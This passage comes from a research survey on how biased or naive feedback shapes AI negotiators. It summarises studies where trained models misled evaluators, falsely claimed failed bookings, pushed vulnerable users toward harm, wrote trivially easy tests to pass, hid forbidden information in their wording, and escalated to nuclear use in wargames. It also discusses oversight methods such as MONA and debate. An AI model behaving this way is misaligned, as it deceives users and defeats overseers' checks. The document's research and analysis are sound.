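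| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become careless. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and argued for those answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

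Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on whether the answer was actually correct. Correctness improved, and evaluators approved far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that errors in Wen and colleagues' code made their setup unrealistic. They found that the reward models never received the passage the questions were about, so these models could not reward correct answers and could only favour arguments that sounded good. The code also cut the passages so short that in about 87 percent of cases the remaining text was not enough to work out the answer. According to the critics, Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information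 by design, because human evaluators often have to judge without it.

Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward, but supplied the full passage, used a newer model, and had it reason before answering. Training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations, the experiment with the task-specific reward, or the programming experiment, where the code had shortened about a third of the problem descriptions.

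The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, at least for the questions. But the missing passage makes the experiment more relevant to naive feedback, because an overseer who reads a negotiation without knowing what the counterpart has already committed to is in a similar position to the reward model. The rerun suggests that supplying the missing facts can lead training to teach the task itself instead of persuasion. It does not show how much of the improvement came from better feedback, because Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model being trained.

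### When the overseer misses part of what happened

Lang and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a theory of feedback from overseers with incomplete information. Such an overseer has to guess what they did not see, and their score reflects what they believe happened. On average, for any way of behaving,

believed value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

Training increases the value that overseers believe the model's behaviour has. Suppose training settles on behaviour that is worse than the best available behaviour but that overseers value more. By the equation, they must then overestimate the new behaviour more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both.

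Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation *deceptive inflation*. For example, a delegate could settle openly for 50, or it could win 60 with a threat and lose 30 later when the counterpart retaliates. An overseer who reads only the signed agreement will score the threat at 60, although it is worth 30. The delegate may not intend to deceive anyone, since training rewards it for the agreement without counting the later loss.

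In *overjustification*, an agent gives up some value to correct its overseer's underestimate of its performance. Suppose a delegate quietly checks whether its counterpart has made a commitment, which makes the negotiation worth 55. The overseer cannot see the check, suspects the delegate of carelessness, and scores the result at 45. If the delegate gives up 5 to prove that it checked, the true value drops to 50 but the score rises to 50, so training will favour the proof. A delegate might similarly learn to make a show of toughness that impresses its overseer but leaves its principal worse off.

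Developers can sometimes recover the right reward by modelling what the overseer saw and believed, but in other cases the feedback fits several rewards equally well. The method also requires developers to know what the overseer missed. If they missed it too, they will not know to include it in the model.

### Manipulating a minority of users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. One task showed deceptive inflation in practice. A user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it mentioned the error. The assistant learned to say that it had made the booking, or to talk the user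 out of the trip.

In another task, users described a harmful desire, such as taking drugs again, and some of them rewarded the assistant for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues call these users *gameable*, meaning that harmful behaviour can win their approval. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful desires, while giving the others appropriate advice. This model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

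The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up to 75 percent of the training data, but it could improve the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned instead to steer users away from booking, which the filter caught less often.

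It is hard to say how common such behaviour would be in practice, because the users were simulated. The researchers chose tasks where they expected problems, wrote the instructions that made some users gameable, and describe one of their setups as unrealistic. However, Chandna and colleagues, one of whom also worked on this study, say that optimising for user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people.

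Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about a paid annotator, so it cannot adapt to that person's weaknesses as it can to a user's. A delegate may not need that information, because its behavior can vary with the kind of negotiation it is in. If overseers judge ordinary haggling well and commitments badly, a delegate can learn to haggle sensibly and commit recklessly. Overseers who are right 98 percent of the time could still teach it to behave badly in the other 2 percent, which may include the only negotiations that could end in disaster.

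### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, come closer to strategic competition because they rewarded models for beating a rival. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each real product, candidate or news article, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, each read both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the message the majority chose. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments.

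They then compared the trained models with the originals on new material, and used GPT-4o to look for misleading or harmful content. The results for text feedback were:

| Task and model | Win rate above 50% (points) | Harmful behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.04 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
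| Elections, Llama | 4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Success and dishonesty both increased in five of the six rows, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, which attracted a larger audience while spreading less disinformation. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in election messages and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often on social media.

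Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Llama's sales pitches became 14 percent more likely to misrepresent the product, or about three more pitches per thousand. The abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3 percent increase in sales, but in the tables that sales figure is for the other training method, where misrepresentation rose by only 5.7 percent. The largest increase, in Qwen's social media posts, was about 31 more misleading posts per thousand.

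The gain in persuasiveness seen with simulated readers also appeared with human readers. In El and Zou's test, people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 paired comparisons, or 56 percent.

The audience judged the messages without seeing the product description, biography or article behind them, so it was a good example of a naive judge that could not tell true claims from invented ones. Testing a second audience with access to the facts would show how much of the dishonesty depends on this ignorance and how much comes from competition itself.

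The competition is also simpler than bargaining. Each side sends one message without seeing the other's, neither can make a threat or a binding promise, and one of them always wins. A competitor can at worst lose the audience, whereas two delegates can both lose everything if each irrevocably demands 60 percent. The experiment supports the expectation that naive judges teach models to win by bad means, but it does not test whether such judges teach models to risk a breakdown in bargaining.

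### A curve of safety against feedback quality

The measured curves show how a chatbot's response quality, as scored by a gold model, changes with the amount of feedback and, to some extent, with random error. Because they track average quality on general requests, a developer can't use them to look up how safely a delegate will bargain given the quality of its feedback.

Even the reassuring result about noise may not carry over to bargaining. Aouad and colleagues made labels more likely to be reversed when the gold model rated two responses almost equally, so most of the errors were in close calls. But an overseer who overlooks the harm done when bargaining breaks down chooses wrongly between options whose true values are far apart.

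The only evidence on bias comes from isolated comparisons. Wen and colleagues compared flawed rewards with correct ones, and Chandna and colleagues compared training with and without the full passage. Both found results in the expected direction, but neither tested intermediate levels of bias or involved negotiation. The Kimi K2.6 experiment described earlier used strategic games, but it rewarded the model with accurate payoffs, so it provides little evidence about biased overseers.

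The curve may well be steep. Suppose a share f of overseers prefer the demand for 60 because they overlook the cost of breakdown, while the rest prefer 50. By the usual formula, a reward model fitted to their comparisons gives the higher demand an advantage of log(f/(1 − f)). Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model then ideally multiplies the odds of that demand by (f/(1 − f))^b, where b is the strength of the optimisation. If the original model demands 60 one time in ten, the trained model does so this often:

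| Overseers who overlook the cost | Weak optimisation (b = 1) | Strong optimisation (b = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 14% | 86% |

Whether 40 or 60 percent of overseers make the mistake has little effect under weak optimisation but determines how the delegate behaves under strong optimisation. Training more overseers to recognise the harm caused by breakdown might therefore appear useless until they become the majority, and then have a very large effect. A curve measured under weak optimisation would not show this threshold.

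An experiment could test the prediction by training copies of one model on labels from different mixtures of naive and informed overseers. The researchers would keep the number of labels and the amount of random error constant, and repeat the training at several strengths of optimisation. They would have to report results separately for negotiations that involve commitments, since a good overall average could hide a delegate that is reckless only in those negotiations. They would also need to count breakdowns directly, in negotiations with counterparts that can make commitments of their own. Distinguishing a breakdown rate of 1 percent from one of 0.5 percent takes about 4,700 negotiations per model, which is feasible in simulation but far more than human overseers could read closely.

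## Tests of finished models in bargaining and conflict

The training experiments in the previous section varied the feedback and measured the effect, but mostly in tasks without threats or binding promises. Researchers can test a finished model in a negotiation or a simulated nuclear crisis, but its moves depend on the text it learned from, the people who rated it, automatic rewards for mathematics and coding, and the researchers' prompt. A rash or timid move is therefore good evidence about that model in that setting, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the feedback it received.

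### Trading chips

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared people, language models and statistical agents in the same chip-trading game as the 243-person study of AI help. In groups of three, 216 people played 144 games for real money. The researchers then replayed each game from the same starting chips with groups made up entirely of GPT-4o, of Gemini 1.5 Pro (both models from 2024) or of statistical agents. A statistical agent assigns a probability to each set of values that the other players might have, rules out the sets that conflict with their answers, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain.

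The statistical agents gained the most in every version of the game, and achieved 74 percent of the possible gains in the simplest one. GPT-4o did about as well as people, and Gemini did worse. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, while the language models sometimes offered as many as five chips for one, and many of their proposals left the proposer worse off. The other players rejected few of the language models' offers but often rejected the statistical agents' proposals, which asked for more chips than they gave.

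A group's total doesn't show such concessions. Suppose a model trades five chips that it values at 20 cents each for one that it values at 70 cents, losing 30 cents. If the other player values the five chips at 40 cents each and the one at 50 cents, that player gains $1.50, and the group's total rises by $1.20. In these games, every player in a group was the same model, so a player that gave value away on its own turn could get some back on the others' turns. A delegate with this habit would get much less back from a counterpart that bargained like the statistical agents.

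The language models were also slightly more likely to trade away chips they needed for a better offer later, which is a small-scale version of committing too early.

Qian and colleagues suggest three causes for the concessions. Training on cooperative dialogues may reward models for avoiding friction, models may favour cautious replies because nobody scored them on results, or they may have learned to avoid unequal outcomes. The first two would fit action-level feedback. The researchers tested none of these explanations, and the models may simply have planned badly. Making them compare several proposals before choosing one did not significantly change their gains.

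### Agreement without much gain

Newer models also reach agreement easily, but they leave much of the value unclaimed. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgenticPay, a set of 160 simulated negotiations over online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. The study tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct and InternVL3-38B. The same model played buyer and seller in each negotiation.

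The two sides negotiate a price and other terms, such as the length of a lease or the speed of delivery. Each side privately knows the worst price it can accept and how much it values each term. Changing the price only moves money from one side to the other, but the other terms can create value. For example, if a tenant would pay $40 a month to have utilities included and providing them costs the landlord $25, including them creates $15 a month for the two to share. To find such terms, each model must infer what the other side values.

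The models ran out of time in only 0.6 to 8.2 percent of the tasks, and negotiations ended within seven rounds on average. But the average deal captured only 57 to 67 percent of the greatest possible joint gain, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues counted a deal as efficient if it came within 5 percentage points of the maximum, and as fair if the product of the two sides' shares was at least 0.20. This fairness standard is generous, since a 70–30 split of the full gain meets it. Even so, at most 8.9 percent of any model's deals met both standards. Claude reached efficient deals most often, in 21.2 percent of its agreements, but only 8.5 percent of its agreements were both efficient and fair. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 14.5 and 8.1 percent.

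On the benchmark's main measure, which runs up to 100, Gemini scored 42.3, GPT-5.4 scored 35.6 and Claude scored 34.8. Roughly half of each score comes from reaching any deal, because a deal that leaves neither side worse off earns about 20 points before any adjustment for quality. A failed negotiation loses only 2.6 points. A delegate that accepts any tolerable offer therefore does fairly well on this benchmark, although accepting such offers could attract threats in other settings.

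Liu and colleagues also tested whether models would agree to reckless contract terms. A scripted buyer offered the full asking price but slipped an extreme clause into the contract, such as a right to refunds for a century. Sellers played by GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL consistently refused. This is encouraging, but a clause like that is easy to recognise. The danger is less obvious when a firm demand is dangerous only because the counterpart may be making one too.

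### Promises and contracts

AgenticPay ends when the parties agree, so it does not test whether models keep their agreements. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a four-by-four board, and each step uses up a chip of the same colour as the square. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green chips. A player who reaches the far corner earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't earns nothing.

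In the version that the researchers focused on, players cannot swap chips. They can promise to pay for some of each other's later steps, but they can fail to pay when the time comes. Six models, all from 2025, played against copies of themselves on 80 boards:

| Model | Both players finished | Promised payments not made |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 1% |
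| Llama 4 Scout | 71% | 53% |
| Qwen3-235B | 44% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 23% |
| Qwen3-30B | 26% | 94% |

A player may have run out of the right chips, so a missed payment is not always a betrayal. Most models played each board only once, so small differences between models mean little.

The models did worst at finding bargains between unequal players. On half the boards, the red player could finish alone, while the blue player needed at least one red chip. A player who crosses in six steps without help has 10 of 16 chips left and scores 70. Suppose the red player supplies the chip for one of the blue player's steps, and the blue player supplies the chips for two of the red player's. The red player then scores 75, and the blue player scores 65 instead of nothing. To benefit, the red player has to give up a route it can complete with its own chips and cross some blue squares. On these 40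 boards, no model reached a result in which both players did better than they would have without a deal.

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, another model turned the agreement into code, which made the promised payments automatically and gave zero points to any player that could not pay. In another version, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and the judging model reread the negotiation at every turn to decide whether the contract covered the next move.

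The coded contracts helped the players, but the ordinary-language ones could hurt them. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished 61 percent of the time without a contract, 79 percent with a coded contract and 46 percent with an ordinary-language one. Each player needed help with two squares, but both kinds of contract covered only about 1.3 per player on average, so the players usually had to make further deals. With ordinary-language contracts, they proposed about half as many deals, and when they turned one down, they cited the existing contract 94 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent with coded contracts. The models seem to have acted as if a friendly agreement had solved the problem. An overseer who read only the negotiation could easily make the same mistake and score it highly.

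On the unequal boards, coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent but did not significantly change the stronger player's. About half of these contracts had each player pay for the same number of squares. The stronger player may have been generous, or, as Wyse and colleagues suggest, models may have trouble working out a favourable contract and the new route it would allow at the same time. The stronger player's principal misses a gain either way, but better planning would help only if the second explanation is right.

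A third kind of contract let players share the points they earned for finishing. On the unequal boards, stronger players that made take-it-or-leave-it offers negotiated an average net gain of 7.4 points. This figure measures the negotiated terms, so it may understate the losses from ultimatums that ended the talks.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Crisis simulations have higher fictional stakes than these games, where the worst result is a poor score in a single negotiation. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises the two 2024 studies that started this line of work. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described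 the scenario.

Payne, of King's College London, set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other in 21 games. In each game, the two players led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's current choice before making its own, so they faced the same uncertainty as two delegates deciding whether to lock in a demand.

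The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. They saw these actions only as descriptions without numbers. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident. The model that had chosen the action knew about the accident, but its opponent did not.

| Model | Games in which it used nuclear weapons | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
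|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Most of this nuclear use was tactical, meaning strikes limited to military targets in the disputed area. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when accidents pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. Across about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight actions involving concession or surrender. The most conciliatory choice they made was to return to the starting position, which they did 45 times.

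Threats seldom worked. After an opponent took a nuclear-level action, models reduced their aggression only 25 percent of the time, and 18 percent of the time once the opponent had used nuclear weapons. The models in these crises kept making threats even though they usually met resistance, whereas counterparts in the earlier threat game stop threatening a delegate that reliably refuses.

In open-ended games, GPT-5.2's highest level of escalation was typically a conventional or early nuclear warning, but in games with a deadline it came close to full nuclear war. In one game with a deadline, Claude held a large territorial lead with one turn left. GPT-5.2 had failed to carry out an earlier nuclear threat, which Claude took as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. Claude predicted a demonstration of nuclear force, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Claude's forecast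 resembles the mistake a delegate makes when it learns how counterparts behave in one setting and then meets them in another.

GPT-5.2 played only twelve games and won six. If deadlines made no difference, its wins would still be divided at least this unevenly between games with and without deadlines about 6 percent of the time. The deadlines were also part of particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details. He recommends testing a model's safety both with and without time pressure, which is sensible even if the size of this effect is uncertain.

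Credible threats did not make the games safer either. In one game between Claude and a copy of itself, each side rated the other's credibility highly, yet they crossed the nuclear threshold by the fourth turn and the game ended by the seventh. This result fits Clifton's warning that better commitment devices may increase losses, but one game cannot confirm it.

It is harder to say whether any of these wars counts as unendorsed conflict. The models played national leaders with no principal to consult, and the researcher gave one side a leader with a high tolerance for risk, so a model that escalated may have been following its instructions. The rules also produced a winner in every game, which gave a losing side little reason to concede. Payne suggests that training may let models learn escalation but not surrender, or that models may reason as if any concession would be disastrous for their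 reputation. The role and the rules could also explain part of the result. Running the same scenarios with people as the leaders, or with instructions to protect the population first, would help separate these explanations.

### Where the behaviour comes from

The models in the trading game conceded too readily, while those in the nuclear crises never conceded. A general habit of agreeableness, learned from human raters, could explain the first result but not the second. Raters mostly see ordinary requests, so they may influence a model more in a friendly exchange than in a wargame, where it may instead draw on the strategic writing and fiction in its training text. This explanation would fit both results, but no experiment here tests it. The tests also used different models and rewarded different things, which may account for some of the difference.

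Payne asks whether human feedback gives models strategic blind spots, but comparing three companies' models cannot answer this, because they differ in their training text, size and every later stage of training. Some differences between companies seem to persist across model versions. Payne describes his earlier study with Alloui-Cros (2025) of almost 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's stayed cooperative even when this greatly hurt their results, and Anthropic's adapted to the opponent. He sees similar patterns in the crisis games, which used newer models. This suggests that something in each company's methods has a lasting effect, but does not show that human feedback is the cause.

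The prompt and setup can change a model's results even when its training stays the same. In AgenticPay, each agent privately estimates the other side's limit before it writes a message. When Liu and colleagues removed this step from Qwen3-VL, its score fell by 3.5 points in two-party negotiations and by 5.7 in larger markets. The effect is even clearer with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Qian and colleagues left out of their main analysis because it could not carry out basic profitable trades. Yet in the 243-person study, it helped groups more than any other delegate. The difference must come from how the two teams used the model, so a developer who saw only one of these results could badly misjudge the model.

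Comparing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with its finished version would remove some of this uncertainty. Qian, Liu, Wyse, Payne and their colleagues tested only finished models. Researchers could make the comparison with open-weight models whose developers publish both versions, though a base model may need several sample negotiations in its prompt before it plays properly. Any difference between the versions would still combine the effects of human ratings, imitation of written examples and automatic rewards. To isolate the effect of the ratings, researchers would need copies of the model saved just before and just after training on them.

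These tests also had no real stakes when the models played, although the people in the trading game earned money from their own trades. Companies have begun to use language models in actual deals, such as the supply-chain contracts that Qian and colleagues mention. Records of such deals could show whether a delegate behaves differently when a counterpart can walk away or retaliate. The records would have to include failed negotiations and what followed them, because a supplier that published only its average savings could make a delegate look excellent while leaving out the customers the delegate had driven away.

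### Rash commitments

The delegate that locks in 60 percent makes a more specific mistake than these games measure, and the Center on Long-Term Risk is developing tests for it. The tests cover both whether models recommend rash commitments and how they reach their decisions. One failure they cover is neglecting to learn about safer arrangements before a high-stakes decision, despite having a clear reason, enough time and the right tools to do so. Others are misjudging a counterpart's incentives and being overconfident about questions on which experts disagree.

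The researchers plan to start with conversations, move on to negotiations in which models delegate to other agents, and then use richer environments, including Payne's crisis simulation. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026; “SPI” stands for safe Pareto improvement) describes a workflow for these tests and gives DiGiovanni's rough sense of which answers are clearly bad. The researchers first aim to find clear examples of failure, which will not show how often models fail. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks such failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and it is unsure how well results from current models will apply to later ones.

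It is hard to decide what counts as a clear mistake. For example, a model might have a good reason to demand 60 percent unconditionally rather than promise to withdraw the demand if the other side has made an incompatible one. A counterpart that knows about such a promise can exploit it by making a high demand of its own. It is easier to fault a model that had time to check what the other side had done but did not think to check.

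Even a model that considers the right alternatives may reason about them badly. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that current models help with some tasks but are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. This assessment is based on its researchers' experience using the models, not on a measured comparison.

Other tests cover how models reason about decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a model may correctly work out what causal and evidential decision theory each recommend and still prefer one of them, so a test needs separate questions for skill and preference. The Center on Long-Term Risk points to a dataset by Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) on reasoning about decision theory. Training can also change a model's preference, as it did in the Kimi K2.6 experiment, so developers would have to repeat the test after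 each round of training.

A model could also do well on tests for rash commitments by avoiding all commitments. This would be a poor result, because conditional commitments can make cooperation possible. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that training based on its tests could delay commitments that would have reduced conflict, so it focuses on narrow errors in reasoning instead of trying to change how models bargain in general.

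## Trials of better feedback

A developer whose delegate makes rash commitments can try to improve the feedback that taught it to make them. Researchers have tested several ways to help overseers give better feedback, mainly on shopping advice, programming and factual questions. None of these trials trained a delegate to deal with threats or binding commitments, so the case for using a method in bargaining depends on which of the overseer's mistakes it corrects.

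### Showing the overseer what happens next

A rater who scores advice right after reading it has to guess its consequences, and the advice can influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A chatbot advises a user, the user makes a decision, and a language model simulates the result. The rater scores the advice only after seeing the simulated result.

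The main test was an online shop. The chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, and the user had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, that they had to ask the chatbot about. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid. When the researchers trained the chatbot on immediate ratings, it learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Its ratings rose during training, but users' purchase scores fell below zero. When the researchers trained it on ratings given in hindsight, both the ratings and the purchase scores improved.

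The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of one of two trained chatbots:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought.

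In bargaining, hindsight could correct an overseer who counts a breakdown as zero. If a simulation continued after the talks failed, the overseer would see the further loss of 940 units in the demand game. But if the overseer saw only one simulated result for each reply, a 5 percent chance of breakdown would mean that demanding 60 still looked better in 95 percent of comparisons. Liang and colleagues also trained on comparisons, so their method could teach the wrong demand.

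The overseer needs to see many results at once. In a batch of 100 simulated negotiations, two breakdowns are enough to make demanding 60 worse than demanding 50. About 96 percent of batches would contain at least two breakdowns if each negotiation had a 5 percent chance of breaking down, but only about 60 percent would if the chance were 2 percent. Detecting rarer disasters takes larger batches, and somebody has to add up the results because the overseer can't read them all.

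Feedback based on hindsight could still train a delegate to give in to threats. In the threat game, a simulation that starts after the threat will favour conceding, because it omits the counterpart's earlier decision about whether this delegate was worth threatening. Developers could start the simulation before that decision and tell the simulated counterparts how the delegate usually responds. If a fifth of the counterparts threaten regardless, a delegate that always refuses loses an average of 20 per encounter, while one that always concedes loses 40.

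Liang and colleagues argue that the method can tolerate mistakes by the simulator because the simulator's forecasts don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by making outcomes sound better than they are. This protects against persuasion but not against other sources of error. A simulator that learned from stories in which the other side usually backs down will show too few breakdowns in every batch. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss the causes and effects in a long process with many stages, like most serious negotiations.

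Hindsight can also hide the benefits of caution. In the shopping study, people who didn't buy anything learned nothing more about the products. Similarly, an overseer who sees only what followed a modest offer won't see the breakdown that the offer avoided, unless developers also simulate the bolder offer.

### Approving one step at a time

Training on results can teach an AI a plan that its overseer never noticed. Suppose an AI delegate puts an ambiguous clause into a draft contract, then uses it three rounds later to extract a payment. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the clause credit for the payment, even if the overseer saw the clause and thought it was harmless.

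Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to remove this incentive. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards,

while MONA favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing its results. The delegate would get credit for the ambiguous clause only if the overseer saw a use for it and approved.

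The Google DeepMind researchers compared the two methods in three settings. In one, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. With MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

In the next setting, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. In the made-up data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its wording, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using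 nationality. In the last setting, a simple grid game, an agent with a long planning horizon learned to block a camera to collect a reward twice, but the MONA agent did not.

MONA therefore prevents a delegate from learning multi-step strategies that its overseer did not foresee, but it does not improve the overseer's strategic judgement. In the demand game with a 5 percent chance of breakdown, an overseer who ignores the cost of breakdown approves the higher demand, and MONA trains the delegate to make it. Ordinary training on accurate results would have taught the delegate to make the lower demand, but MONA removes the evidence that could have corrected the mistake.

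MONA could be the better method for handling threats if the overseer understands deterrence, because the overseer could approve refusing a threat even when refusal loses more in the present encounter than giving in would.

MONA is also poorly suited to commitments because a commitment can do all its damage in one step. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent harmful behaviour that earns a high reward in a single step, and that steps should be kept safely below the size that could do unacceptable harm. Locking in a demand for 60 percent breaks that rule. Developers could split the step in two by having the delegate propose the commitment and wait for a separate decision. The delay would be a disadvantage in a commitment race, so the developers might be tempted to remove it.

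The researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems, partly because it can prevent an AI from learning excellent strategies that people do not understand. In the grid game, approval with random errors could still produce good behaviour, though larger errors required a longer planning horizon. This is somewhat reassuring about careless overseers, whose errors are random, but less so about naive overseers, who make the same error each time.

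### Combining hindsight with approval

The two methods could be combined by letting the overseer see a simulated outcome before approving a step, but an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows how this can fail. They based approval of each rewritten loan application on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading it. The model being trained learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the copy responded to the tone, which brought back the trick that MONA had removed. A delegate could similarly learn a phrase that makes simulated counterparts concede for no good reason, and the overseer would see only that the phrase worked.

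Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how safe they are. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help if they had to finish the task themselves, which restricts the AI to plans the overseer could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be if the AI carries on. Consulting a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, ranks next. Basing approval on simulated outcomes ranks lower, and basing it on the real outcome ranks lowest because that amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

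A naive overseer has the most to gain from the stronger predictor. A team of negotiators and game theorists could point out that the counterpart may also be committing itself. But the overseer would have to ask the right question. If the overseer asks only whether a demand will earn a high score, the team might correctly predict that it will, because the team knows the overseer likes firmness.

Another compromise would train the overseers on thousands of simulated negotiations by other delegates, including what happened after talks broke down. They would then approve or reject new moves without seeing the moves' results. This would give them experience of rare disasters without rewarding a delegate for exploiting the simulator during its own training. Some risk would remain, because an overseer may approve a kind of move that worked in the past without knowing why it worked.

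### Debate and critique

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, which may help the judge decide questions they could not have answered alone. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, where one AI argues for an answer unopposed. An overseer who hears only a delegate's case for a firm demand is in a similar position to the judge in consultancy.

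*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial with human judges. Across five experiments, 507 people each chose between two statements about little-known scientific or technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. In the main debate experiment, the share of correct answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after judges read arguments that Claude Opus 4.5 had written for both sides. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which was 51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after.

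Debate thus helped people correct mistaken beliefs, which more labels from the same people would not have done. But people still chose the wrong one of two answers more than 40 percent of the time. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but their test found no significant change (p = 1.0). This is therefore weak evidence that an overseer who learns about one dangerous commitment will recognise the next.

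Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, possibly by chance. Both models already answered most questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than the people did.

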